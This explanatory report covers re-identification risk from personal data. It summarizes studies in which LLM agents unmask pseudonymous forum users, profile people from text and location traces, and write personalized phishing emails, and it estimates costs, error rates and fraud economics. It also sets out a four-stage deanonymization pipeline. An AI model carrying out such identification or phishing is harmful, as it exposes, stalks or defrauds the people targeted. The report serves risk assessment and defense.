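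The scaling law also explains why adding up bits can mislead. The 28.3-bit rule is exact only if every combination is equally common. In real data, some people have very rare combinations while many others share a few common ones, and an average does not show this. With an average of 40 bits, well above the 33 needed for the world's population, the forecast share of correct matches worldwide can be 99 percent or 45 percent, depending on how uneven the distribution is. Adding up bits gives a rough check on whether identification is possible at all, but estimating how many people could be identified requires a count or a fitted curve.

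### Measuring unicity on a dataset

Anyone who holds a dataset can measure its unicity with a short program.

1. **Define a point** as an outsider might know it, for example a 500-meter cell and a one-hour window. A definition accurate to the second makes everyone unique and tells you nothing.
2. **Group the records by person.** If one person has two advertising IDs, join them where possible.
3. **Draw p points at random** from one person's records, starting with p = 1.
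4. **Search the whole dataset** for everyone whose records include all p points. The person counts as unique if nobody else's do.
5. **Repeat for many people**, and then for larger p. The unicity at p is the share who were unique. With 1,000 randomly chosen people and a result of 90 percent, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

If the dataset is a sample, step 4 overstates uniqueness in the population. One remedy is to run the test on several smaller subsets and fit the scaling law to the results. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes another remedy, for tables of personal details. The method generates an artificial population from the sample, draws a new sample from that population, and counts how many matches between the new sample and the artificial population are correct.

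The chance that someone will be identified depends on unicity, on whether the dataset covers that person, and on whether an attacker knows enough points about them. The most common misreading treats unicity alone as that chance. In the invented town of 100,000, suppose a location file covers 59 percent of residents and four points single out 95 percent of those. A fraudster who has four correct points for one resident in 20 can identify 0.59 × 0.05 × 0.95 of the town, or 2.8 percent, a modest risk. The same file is a serious risk to a woman whose stalker can watch her, because he already has her four points and his chance of identifying her is 0.59 × 0.95, or 56 percent.

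Unicity also assumes that the known points come from the dataset itself, but an attacker often has information from a different period, and habits change. *Identifying People by Their Browsing Histories* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a study of about 52,000 Firefox users in which 99 percent of browsing profiles were unique, but the researchers could re-identify only about half of the users who had visited 50 or more sites.

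Using random points is another simplification. They come mostly from places where a person spends a lot of time. A real attacker may instead know one unusual trip, which narrows the search much more, or only the person's home and workplace. For an attacker who knows only home and workplace, *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a finding that the two most-visited phone towers could identify up to 35 percent of a network's users. The test is worth rerunning with the points each likely attacker would have.

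A low result can also understate the risk. In the card data, increasing the number of points an attacker knew from four to ten raised unicity from under 15 percent to over 80 percent. Averages also hide differences between groups. At full resolution, four purchases were enough to single out 93 percent of women and 89 percent of men, and high earners more often than low earners. An attacker may not even need to single anyone out. If five travel cards fit what the attacker knows about a man, and all five were used for a trip to the same clinic on the same day, the attacker learns about the man's visit without knowing which card is his.

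## Measuring what AI agents add to identification and profiling

The attacks on film ratings, phone traces and card payments all started from tables, where every record had the same kinds of entries, so a program could compare them. Forum posts, interviews and chat logs lack this structure. To find the person behind a pseudonymous account, an investigator had to read hundreds of comments, notice details such as a city, a former employer and an unusual hobby, and then look for someone who matched them all, which could take hours.

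Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read text for clues to a person's identity, and an agent built on one can also search the web. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognize, but at lower cost. An assessor therefore needs to know how much better or cheaper an agent is than the tools an attacker could already use. That advantage differs a good deal between kinds of data.

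### Profiles from text

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models short public texts and asked for the writer's location, income, sex and similar attributes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeat one example in *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), in which the writer complains about waiting for a hook turn on the way to work, mentions the price of a 34d and remembers watching Twin Peaks after school. A model can conclude that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 in Melbourne, though she states none of this. Thees, Müller and Templ report in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) that the first guesses of the models in Staab's study were up to 85 percent accurate, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and 240 times the speed.

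*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended profiling from single texts to whole accounts. Its system, AutoProfiler, uses four agents to collect a pseudonymous user's activity and turn it into a profile. Lermen and colleagues report that the attributes it extracted were 85 to 92 percent accurate, but add that Du and colleagues still searched LinkedIn by hand to link profiles to real people.

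An attacker who already has a person's name can use an AI agent to find out more about them. Chen and colleagues built a system that starts from a name and an affiliation and uses each new fact to choose the next search. They tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists. Their abstract combines figures from different models when it reports over 90 percent accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. With GPT-4o, the system took about five minutes and 92 percent of its facts were correct, but the model refused 30 percent of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system cost under $3, rarely refused, and got 93 percent of its facts right, but it took 21 minutes. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts per person, all correct. The Gemini version found 96 per person, of which about seven would have been wrong at its 93 percent accuracy rate.

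Chen and colleagues chose academics as a worst case because they leave an unusually full public record. A second group of 30 volunteers had more varied jobs and ages. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 facts about each of them in six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92 percent of the facts correct. From one person's posts about cafés and restaurants, the agent worked out a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of income.

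Accuracy of this kind doesn't measure how much the agent missed. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) partly accounts for missed facts by reporting an F1 score, which falls when a system overlooks facts or invents them. Its agents scored 97.3 percent at extracting facts from participants' public social media data, and the agents' guesses about unstated attributes averaged 4.73 out of 5.

### From a profile to a name

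Linking a profile to a person takes more than a good summary. Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four stages.

1. **Extract.** A model reads the posts and lists what they reveal about the writer, such as city, profession, hobbies and opinions.
2. **Search.** A program converts each summary into a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, then retrieves the nearest candidates from thousands of profiles. An agent with web access can use a search engine instead.
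3. **Reason.** A model compares the best candidates with the summary in detail and picks one, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system rates how confident it is in each match, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen level.

Calibration raises precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, but lowers recall, the share of all targets correctly found. An attacker who keeps only the surest matches makes fewer mistakes but finds fewer people.

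The most realistic test used an agent with web access. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, handles and personal web addresses from the profiles but kept details such as employers and interests. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly (67 percent recall at 90 percent precision), and gave no name for nearly all the rest. It cost $1 to $4 per person. On Reddit, a discussion site, the agent named 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for résumé advice, probably because many in the résumé group discussed software work in general terms.

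The team also used transcripts in which scientists told an AI interviewer about their work. The AI company Anthropic had published these with some details removed. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who described their past research, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real names, so the count of nine rests on the researchers' careful judgment.

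A larger experiment without web search measured what each stage contributed. The system tried to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99 percent precision, it found 45.1 percent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 percent for an adapted version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method. Search without the reasoning stage found 4.4 percent. A separate analysis in the same paper reports 33 percent instead of 45.1 percent for the same pool and precision, so the exact figure is uncertain.

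How far agents outperform the older method depends partly on the kind of data. The older method was designed for film ratings, and to use it on forum posts, Lermen and colleagues had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to pick out Netflix users from a pool of 1,000, using a few altered film ratings. With eight ratings, the older method was right 98 percent of the time and GPT-5 99 percent. With two, GPT-5 was right 79 percent of the time and the older method 56 to 60 percent, but another model, Claude 4.5, was right only 53 percent of the time. Agents therefore have a large advantage with text but add little when an attacker has a tidy table and several known data points.

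How much someone has written also affects how easily they can be identified. Lermen and colleagues separated the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a general film forum and those from specialist ones, then tried to match the two sets using only opinions about films. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Conversations with AI assistants seem to vary in the same way. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 revealing ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, with names masked, and it identified one member. The other conversations mostly narrowed the search to a broad group.

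### How far the results carry over

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide their identity. Lermen and colleagues say the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so the 67 percent figure is not an estimate for the general public.

A later experiment suggests how wide the gap could be. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best model setups identified 47 to 48 percent of these people. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, only 43 interviews, or 3.4 percent, gave a match that held up on repeated runs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because they used a weaker model for most of the second search and set a stricter standard. But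 the real interviewees were not selected for having a public profile, which must explain some of the difference.

Identification rates in the artificial interviews also varied widely by occupation. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of professors and 6 percent of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications point to one person, while an actor shares each film with a whole cast. The risk of identification could differ as much between a town's teachers and its plumbers.

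Other findings suggest the danger is greater than these rates imply. For six model setups, keeping only the names marked as highly confident raised precision from between 18 and 45 percent to between 89 and 97 percent, so an attacker could filter out most wrong names with little extra effort. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, named 15 to 28 percent of the interviewees without searching, using only what they had learned in training. Models are also improving quickly. On 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) named 42 percent of the interviewees and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) named 95 percent.

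### When most accounts have no match

All 338 people in the Hacker News test had a LinkedIn page. In practice, many accounts belong to people who don't appear in the data the attacker searches, and any name the agent gives for such an account is wrong.

Suppose an attacker runs the agent on 1,000 accounts, of which 100 have a match. At 67 percent recall, the agent names 67 people correctly. If it also names the wrong person for 7.4 percent of all accounts, as it did in the test (25 out of 338), it produces 74 wrong names. Precision is then 67 out of 141, or 48 percent, compared with 90 percent in the test, even though the agent's recall and rate of wrong names are the same.

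Lermen and colleagues give the general formula, here with simpler symbols:

precision = πR / [πR + πW + (1 − π)F]

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, R is recall, W is the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong name, and F is the share of unmatchable accounts that get any name. The example sets both W and F at 7.4 percent, but the figure for F is an assumption because the Hacker News test had no unmatchable accounts. The Swiss location study described below included 16 people whom its researchers could not identify by hand, and the agent gave one of them a wrong name. That is 6 percent, but with so few people the true rate could be from under 1 percent to about 30 percent.

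The share of accounts that can be matched also affects the cost of each correct identification, because the attacker pays for every attempt. At $1 to $4 each, 1,000 attempts cost $1,000 to $4,000, however many succeed.

| Accounts with a match, out of 1,000 | Right names | Wrong names | Precision | Cost per right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 670 | 74 | 90% | $1.50 to $6 |
| 500 | 335 | 74 | 82% | $3 to $12 |
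| 100 | 67 | 74 | 48% | $15 to $60 |
| 10 | about 7 | 74 | 8% | $150 to $600 |

An attacker can improve these odds by choosing accounts whose owners probably have public résumés, or by accepting only matches in which the agent is more confident. To get back to 90 percent precision with 100 matchable accounts and the same recall, the agent would have to cut its wrong identifications from 74 to about seven.

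Lermen and colleagues estimate from Reddit data that, with a stricter threshold, an attack could keep 90 percent precision and find at least 9 percent of matchable users even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Their experiment was too small to establish this. At that rarity, 90 percent precision allows only about one false match per million accounts, and the experiment had 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the attack made no errors on those 5,000, its true error rate could still be 0.06 percent, which would put precision below 2 percent. The estimate is reasonably secure down to perhaps one matchable account in 20.

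Even $60 is cheap compared with an investigator's time. An investigator who charged $50 an hour and needed three hours would cost $150 per attempt. An attacker who profits from one attempt in ten would then need to gain more than $1,500 from each success to cover the research, but an agent costing $1 to $4 per attempt lowers that to between $10 and $40. This supports the labor-cost argument for finding people, but the attacker usually has to check the names as well. An attacker can tolerate wrong names when sending deceptive messages, but not when planning to expose or confront a particular writer. People who are wrongly named may also suffer for posts they never wrote.

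### Location records

In a small study with partly artificial data, agents also identified people by name from location traces. Thees and colleagues recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let them use their home and work addresses. They simulated three weeks of phone positions around those addresses, with realistic errors and gaps and some invented leisure stops. The agents worked out the home and work addresses from each trace, checked a national register to see how many homes each building held, and searched directories, company websites and social media for a matching resident.

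The agents named 18 of the 43 people correctly and one wrongly. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24, which comes to $5.35 per correct name. After searching by hand, Thees and colleagues judged 25 of the 43 identifiable, so the agents correctly named 72 percent of the identifiable people and 42 percent of everyone. In a 2007 study by John Krumm, which Thees and colleagues cite for comparison, an automated lookup in a free directory named about 5 percent of 172 drivers from their GPS traces. Krumm used real traces, while Thees and colleagues used simulated ones that cluster neatly around the true address, so better software explains only part of the improvement. Thees and colleagues did not test a simpler method on the same people.

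Where brokers sell names with addresses, an agent may add little. In the invented town, running the Swiss system on the 59,000 people in a location file would cost about $132,000, while the $5,187 contact list from the inventory already connects most home addresses to names. An agent would still help to tell apart people who live together, and it would be more useful in countries where no such list is for sale.

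### Photographs

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 525 real, ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Gemini-3-Flash placed 26 percent of them within a kilometer of the right spot and 58 percent within 25 kilometers. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 17 and 48 percent. Both are lighter models. An attempt cost 17 cents with Gemini-3-Flash and 12 cents with GPT-5-mini, or just under 70 cents per picture placed within a kilometer. Broad features such as vegetation indicated the region, and small local details determined the exact location.

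Shi and colleagues count a guess within one kilometer as street-level accuracy, but a circle of that radius covers about three square kilometers, which in a city can hold thousands of homes. A single photograph will more often reveal a neighborhood than an address. That may be enough to choose between two candidates with the same name, or to supply one of the points that single out a phone in a location file. The models may also have seen some of the pictures in training, since all but 46 came from existing research collections.

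### Payment records

The claim that AI makes it easier to identify people from payment records is still an inference. An agent might search a cardholder's reviews and posts for the few purchases needed to single out their card, but nobody seems to have published a test of this on real card records.

In the closest experiment, Ko and colleagues made pairs of artificial tables with ten people each, one of whom appeared in both. The tables included details such as product categories and unusual numbers of refunds. When asked to find the shared person in 20 such pairs, GPT-5 succeeded 80 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 90 percent. Claude 4.5 also linked the person in 16 of the 20 pairs when asked for ordinary business analysis with no mention of identification, so an analyst could expose a customer without intending to. But because each table had only ten people, we can infer very little from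 these results about whether a model could find one card among a million.

### Running a test

An assessor can measure the risk to a particular population without attacking anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

1. **Recruit people and record the right answers first.** Consent should cover what the agent may look for, which AI company will process the data, and when the results will be deleted. Searches will also turn up relatives and housemates who have agreed to nothing, so the report should contain totals only. Where consent is impractical, artificial records with known answers are an alternative.
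2. **Prepare the data as an attacker would get them.** Take out direct identifiers and block the pages from which the records came. Wen and Li excluded the Reddit forum that supplied their subjects. When they searched for the real interviewees, 60 of the 124 confident answers in the first pass had simply found the published dataset.
3. **Include people who have no match** in the sources the agent will search. Without them, the test can't show how often the agent names a stranger.
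4. **Fix the settings before the real run.** Thees and colleagues adjusted their system on six separate traces, changed nothing during the evaluation, and kept the answers where the agents could not read them.
5. **Give the same records to a simpler method**, such as a directory lookup, and to a person with a time limit. The difference between their results and the agent's is what AI adds.
6. **Run the agent several times**, because its searches vary and a name that appears only once is often wrong.

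With a sample of 100 people and recall near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Measuring how often the agent gives a wrong name requires a larger sample. If the agent is tested on 100 accounts that have no match and names no one, its true rate of false matches could still be 3 percent. In a population where few accounts have a match, that rate would be enough to make most of the names it gives wrong.

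When a vendor or researcher presents a test, the assessor should first ask for recall among everyone tried. Recall among "identifiable" people can be much higher, as in the Swiss test, where it was 72 percent compared with 42 percent for everyone. Wrong names should be counted separately for people with and without a match, so that the assessor can put the local share of matchable accounts into the formula. Recall also depends on the size of the searched pool. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 percent among 1,000 accounts to 55 percent among 89,000. The cost should include failed attempts and human checking. The test report should also name the model and the date, because a low rate measured with an old model may no longer hold.

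## Testing whether personal data makes fraud more effective

An AI agent can now profile a stranger for a few dollars or less, but that makes fraud worse only if the profile helps the fraudster get paid. The cleanest test would be to send randomly chosen people a deceptive message, either with or without personal details, and compare how much money each version brings in. Researchers can't ethically take people's money, so the published experiments measure only clicks or what people say they would do.

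Three of these experiments concern phishing, in which a sender poses as someone trustworthy to get the recipient to open a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. Personalized messages worked better than generic ones in all three experiments, but personal data accounts for less of the gain than the headline figures suggest.

### A field test on 7,741 university employees

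The largest experiment was part of a German university's regular security training. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, started with only the employees' email addresses. A program searched the web for each address and read the first five results. Small language models running on the team's own hardware then wrote a profile, picked a plausible sender such as a conference organizer, and composed a message. The process cost about 3 cents per person.

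The searches found public material on 4,010 of the 7,741 employees (52 percent). Most of these people received a personalized message written by AI. A random 100 received one written by a senior phishing researcher, who used the same kind of material and spent seven minutes on each message. The other employees received one of two generic messages, either a human-written password notice for the university's file-sharing service or an AI-written invitation to a staff survey.

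| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Personalized, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The 10.0 percent that Czybik and colleagues print in the third row is the share of messages sent, not of messages delivered. Two easily confused ratios from the study have circulated. "Nearly three times" compares personalized AI messages with generic ones, while "2.4 times" in the paper compares the human-written personalized messages with the AI-written ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the team's institute, BIFOLD, uses 2.4 for personalized AI messages over generic ones, which fits only if the generic message is the human-written one.

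Neither ratio isolates the effect of personal data, because the two groups contained different kinds of people. About 85 percent of those who received a generic message had no public material online, and such people clicked less often. The team also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public material. Of the 547 whose messages arrived, 32 clicked, or 5.9 percent. Personalization raised the click rate 4.5 percentage points above that, to about 1.8 times the generic rate. Allowing only for chance, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2.3 to 6.8 points.

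Even in this comparison, the messages differed in more than their personal details. The personalized ones offered conferences, training and research partnerships, while the password notice resembled messages from earlier training exercises. A conference invitation might have been more effective than a password notice without mentioning anything about the recipient.

The results also show that more data does not always make a better lure. The team divided the profiles into three groups by length. The personalized message drew clicks from 12.7 percent of people with short profiles and 12.1 percent of those with medium ones, but only 6.3 percent of those with the longest. Among similar people who received a generic message, 5.5 percent clicked, so personalization added almost nothing for the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased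 more and strayed from the facts about the person. Profile lengths were not assigned at random, so people with long public profiles may also be warier or busier.

The human author's 24.2 percent suggests that the small models made poor use of what they found. With only 99 messages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 34 percent, but even the low end is well above the AI's result. Current commercial models would probably do better than those in the study, which had at most 14 billion parameters. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The employees also knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which tends to lower click rates. The university had set its spam filter to let the messages through, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one in 3,949 when the team tested the messages against it.

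### Two smaller experiments

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported much higher click rates. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. A generic message had a click rate of 12 percent. Messages that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself had a rate of 54 percent, as did a message written by human experts. The rate was 56 percent for AI messages that a person could correct before sending.

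That last result is the most informative about the effect of personal data. Everyone in the expert group received the same email, an invitation to apply for research assistant jobs in any field, and it did as well as messages built from individual profiles of people's projects and interests. Most of the advantage over the generic message may therefore have come from knowing that the recipients were students or researchers, and a fraudster needs only a university mailing list for that. The generic message was also a weak baseline, because the team had taken it from their own spam and toned it down until email programs accepted it.

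The groups were too small to settle the matter. Each had about 25 people, so the difference between any two of the successful groups is uncertain by nearly 30 percentage points either way. Still, about 40 percent of those in the AI groups who answered a follow-up question gave personalization as a reason for trusting the message, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group.

A third experiment varied the amount of personal detail in steps. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working Americans for facts about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing messages for each. The participants knew the messages were fake. They rated how convincing each one was, from 0 to 100, and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

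| Level | What the model knew | Mean rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each level added 2.4 points to the rating and raised the odds of choosing the link (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) by 28 percent. The share who said they would click rose by 11 percentage points from the first level to the fourth. Only the fourth level differed clearly from the first in stated clicks, and it used facts about working relationships that an ordinary marketing file would rarely contain. An attacker would more likely find them in public posts, staff pages or a stolen mailbox.

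Wrong details made messages less believable. A third of participants' comments about personalization described it as a weakness, usually because a detail was false, vague or out of place. One message asked a person to bring lesson plans, which that person didn't use. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so the model started with better information than a fraudster would usually have. Someone using error-prone broker files would lose some of the gain.

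Personalization also affected people who did not fall for the message. Among them, the share who would report it fell from 37 percent at the first level of personalization to 28 percent at the fourth, while more chose to delete it. If employees behave this way at work, a personalized campaign could run longer before anyone warns their colleagues. But people who know they are rating fake messages may behave differently from people going through their inbox, and Francia and colleagues do not present their percentages as real click rates.

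Together, the experiments suggest that personal data has a moderate effect on the first step of a fraud. In the study with real clicks and a usable control group, the click rate was about 1.8 times as high when messages used personal data. An organization that already runs phishing exercises could measure the effect more cleanly by adding true personal details for a random half of the recipients and keeping the sender, subject and request the same. It would need nearly 600 people in each half to reliably detect a rise in the click rate from 5.9 to 10.4 percent.

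### Why political persuasion is different

In politics, personal data seems to help much less. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations in which AI models tried to change people's views on political issues. Giving the models information about the person made them only slightly more persuasive, and their training and prompting mattered more. AI can still be persuasive overall, as the title of a 2026 paper states: *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

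The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A phishing message only has to seem real for a few seconds, without changing what the recipient wants or believes about the world. For example, a researcher who already hopes to speak at conferences just needs to believe that an invitation is real. The right name, field and colleague make the story, or pretext, look like ordinary mail, and a click lets the attacker move on to the next step.

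Changing someone's opinion requires reasons that the person finds convincing, and age, job and home town are a poor guide to those reasons. A model in conversation can also ask what the person thinks and respond to the answer, so a file bought beforehand adds little. The evidence from politics is therefore no reason to worry less about phishing, and the phishing results don't show that a government or a campaign could use the same data to change how a population votes.

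Some frauds fall between the two. In a cryptocurrency investment scam, the fraudster may talk to the victim for weeks, win their trust and show them invented profits. Personal data could help choose the victim and start the conversation, but the rest looks more like sustained persuasion. None of the three phishing experiments tested that part, although investment fraud causes the largest reported losses.

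### What an extra click costs and what it earns

Suppose a fraudster sends 100,000 personalized messages at 3 cents each, for $3,000. The published click rates, 10.0 percent with personalization and 3.9 percent without, imply 6,100 extra clicks at 49 cents each. The fairer comparison, between people who all had public material, gives 4,500 extra clicks at 67 cents each, with an uncertainty range of about 44 cents to $1.30.

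A click earns nothing by itself. The extra profit from personalization is

N × (d × s × G × k − m)

where N is the number of messages, d is the rise in the click rate, s is the share of clickers who pay, G is the average payment, k is the share of the money the fraudster manages to keep, and m is the added cost per message. Personalization pays for itself when s × G × k is greater than m/d, which here is 67 cents.

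Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful fraud brings in $136, based on industry estimates. They had no credible figure for the share of people who pay after clicking, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers. Those rates ranged from 0.6 percent for real estate to 7.9 percent for food and drink, with a median of 2.35 percent. The table applies those assumptions to the 4,500 extra clicks and subtracts the $3,000.

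| Share of clickers who pay | Fraudster keeps all | Keeps half | Keeps a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $700 profit | $1,200 loss | $2,600 loss |
| 2.35% | $11,400 profit | $4,200 profit | $1,600 loss |
| 7.9% | $45,300 profit | $21,200 profit | $1,800 profit |

The result changes from a loss to a large profit without any change in the data or the model. The experiments measured neither what people do after clicking nor how much of the money gets through the banks, and these matter at least as much as the click rate. The calculation also leaves out the time a fraudster spends on each victim after the click, which would make the low rows worse if that time costs much.

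AI mainly helps here by making personalization cheap. The human author in the German study was more effective than the models but needed seven minutes per message. That labor costs about $3.50 per extra click at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, and about $22 at the average American wage. If 2.35 percent of people who click pay $136 each, a click is worth about $3.20. Human personalization would therefore lose money at either wage, while AI personalization at 67 cents would make a profit. These figures support the labor-cost argument reasonably well for this kind of fraud.

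This argument is weaker for criminals who hardly pay for labor. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes investment scams run from Southeast Asia by organized groups that force victims of human trafficking to do the work. These groups could already afford to study people one at a time.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 101-person study, estimates that AI increases profitability by up to 50 times for large campaigns. The economic model in the 2024 version assumes that a human expert spends 30 minutes on each recipient, although in the experiment the whole group received the same expert-written email. A fraudster who writes one good message for all the students at a university has much lower costs, and AI would reduce those costs by much less.

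Buying data would also raise the fraudster's costs. The German team used free web pages, but in the invented town a broker profile with age, income and credit rating cost about 10 cents. At that price, a personalized message would cost 13 cents instead of 3, and an extra click would cost about $2.90 if bought data worked as well as web pages did. None of the three experiments tested bought data. A fraudster might still buy profiles to pick out people with savings, which would raise G rather than the click rate.

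The number of extra victims is more useful to an assessor than the fraudster's profit. If there is usable public material on 60 percent of the town's 78,000 adults, a campaign could send 46,800 personalized messages for about $1,400. An extra 4.5 clicks per hundred messages would produce about 2,100 more clicks, and at the three payment rates the town would have 13, 49 or 166 more victims than after a generic campaign of the same size. University staff are not typical residents, so the assessor should present the whole range and use local click rates if an employer has measured them.

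### What complaints to the FBI show

If personalized AI fraud were already common, some of it should appear in crime reports. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2 percent) carried the label "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (about 4 percent of the total).

The label means only that the information in the complaint refers to AI. Someone who receives a well-written email can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, so the FBI's figure probably misses many cases. The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't establish that, since it would look the same if most of these frauds had used no AI. Some complaints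 may also mention AI for another reason, such as the fraudster selling shares in an imaginary AI company.

Many victims never complain. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams and crimes truly cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, more than seven times the FBI total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It estimates that AI-enabled fraud accounted for $6.3 billion, again about 4 percent. Because these estimates build on the FBI's data, the matching percentage doesn't independently confirm the FBI's figure.

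Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, even as AI models improved. This is some evidence against a surge in attacks that people recognize as phishing. It is weaker evidence about successful attacks, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type and may count an email that led to a false invoice as business email compromise. That category cost $3.0 billion in 2025, compared with $216 million for phishing. People may also report convincing messages less often, as they did in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

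These figures don't show how much fraud depended on personal data. It is rarely clear from a complaint whether the fraudster bought a data file, searched the web or dialed numbers at random. An assessor can use the $893 million as the total losses in complaints where victims mentioned AI, but not as an estimate of the damage AI or data brokers caused.

### Banks use personal data too

Restricting personal data could also help fraudsters, because banks use some of the same records to stop them. A bank that knows a customer's usual payees, amounts, devices and locations can question a payment that fits none of them. If it had to delete that history quickly, it would have less to compare a new payment with.

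The FBI report gives some evidence that records help counter a fraud after it has begun. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI found that it had asked for a freeze on the same account a month earlier. The receiving bank alerted the sending bank, which recalled the payment. In another program, investigators used complaint data to find victims of ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams. They notified 3,780 people in 2025, and 78 percent of them had not known they were being defrauded.

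The FBI's team for freezing payments acted on 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 percent, but that equals only about 3 percent of all reported losses. In the profit table, a fraudster may keep less than half of a payment the team acts on, but nearly all of one the victim reports too late. The FBI's figures exclude payments that banks stop themselves, so they don't measure how much fraud banks prevent by using customer data.

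The customer's own history is also less useful for detecting fraud when the customer has been tricked into making the payment, because they pay from their usual phone, at home, with the right password. The size of the payment and the account receiving it may look odd, but the location and device look normal. In the Oregon case, the useful record was about the fraudster's account, and the bank didn't need a marketing profile of the victim.

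Filtering messages is another defense that needs little personal data. Heiding and colleagues asked the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, and it flagged 97 percent of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent, which would make the filter unusable in an office.

The banks' argument therefore justifies letting a bank keep and analyze payment records to detect fraud, and perhaps share warnings about suspicious accounts with other banks. It doesn't justify letting a broker sell data about the same customer's income, health interests and relatives to anyone who asks. Rules that limit how each record may be used can treat the two cases differently, while a rule that only cuts the total amount of data could make fraud harder for banks to detect as well as harder for fraudsters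 to commit.

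## Judging exposure to coercion, stalking and physical attack

Fraud causes many people moderate losses, so an assessor can estimate it from click rates and payments. Coercion and violence affect far fewer people but harm them much more. They also require different information than fraud does. A stalker needs the victim's address, someone planning an ambush needs the victim's routine, and a blackmailer needs a secret that the victim will pay or cooperate to keep.

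Because attacks are rare, a period without any is weak evidence of safety. If nobody has attacked any of a state's 1,000 judges at home in ten years, the true rate could still be 3 per 10,000 judges a year, or an average of three attacks a decade. The assessor therefore has to rely on individual cases and ask what data the attacker had and whether the attack depended on that data.

### From location points to a home or a meeting place

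A single location point may be off by tens of meters, or may have been recorded while the phone's owner was in traffic. Repeated points reduce both problems. If the errors are independent, averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n, so 25 nightly readings reduce an error of 20 meters to 4 meters. In practice averaging helps less, because the same walls disturb the signal every night and the errors are partly shared. Even an accurate point may fall on an apartment building with many households. Still, a few weeks of records are usually enough to locate a home and a workplace. Regular trips elsewhere, such as a weekly visit to a clinic, may reveal a secret that could be used to coerce the owner.

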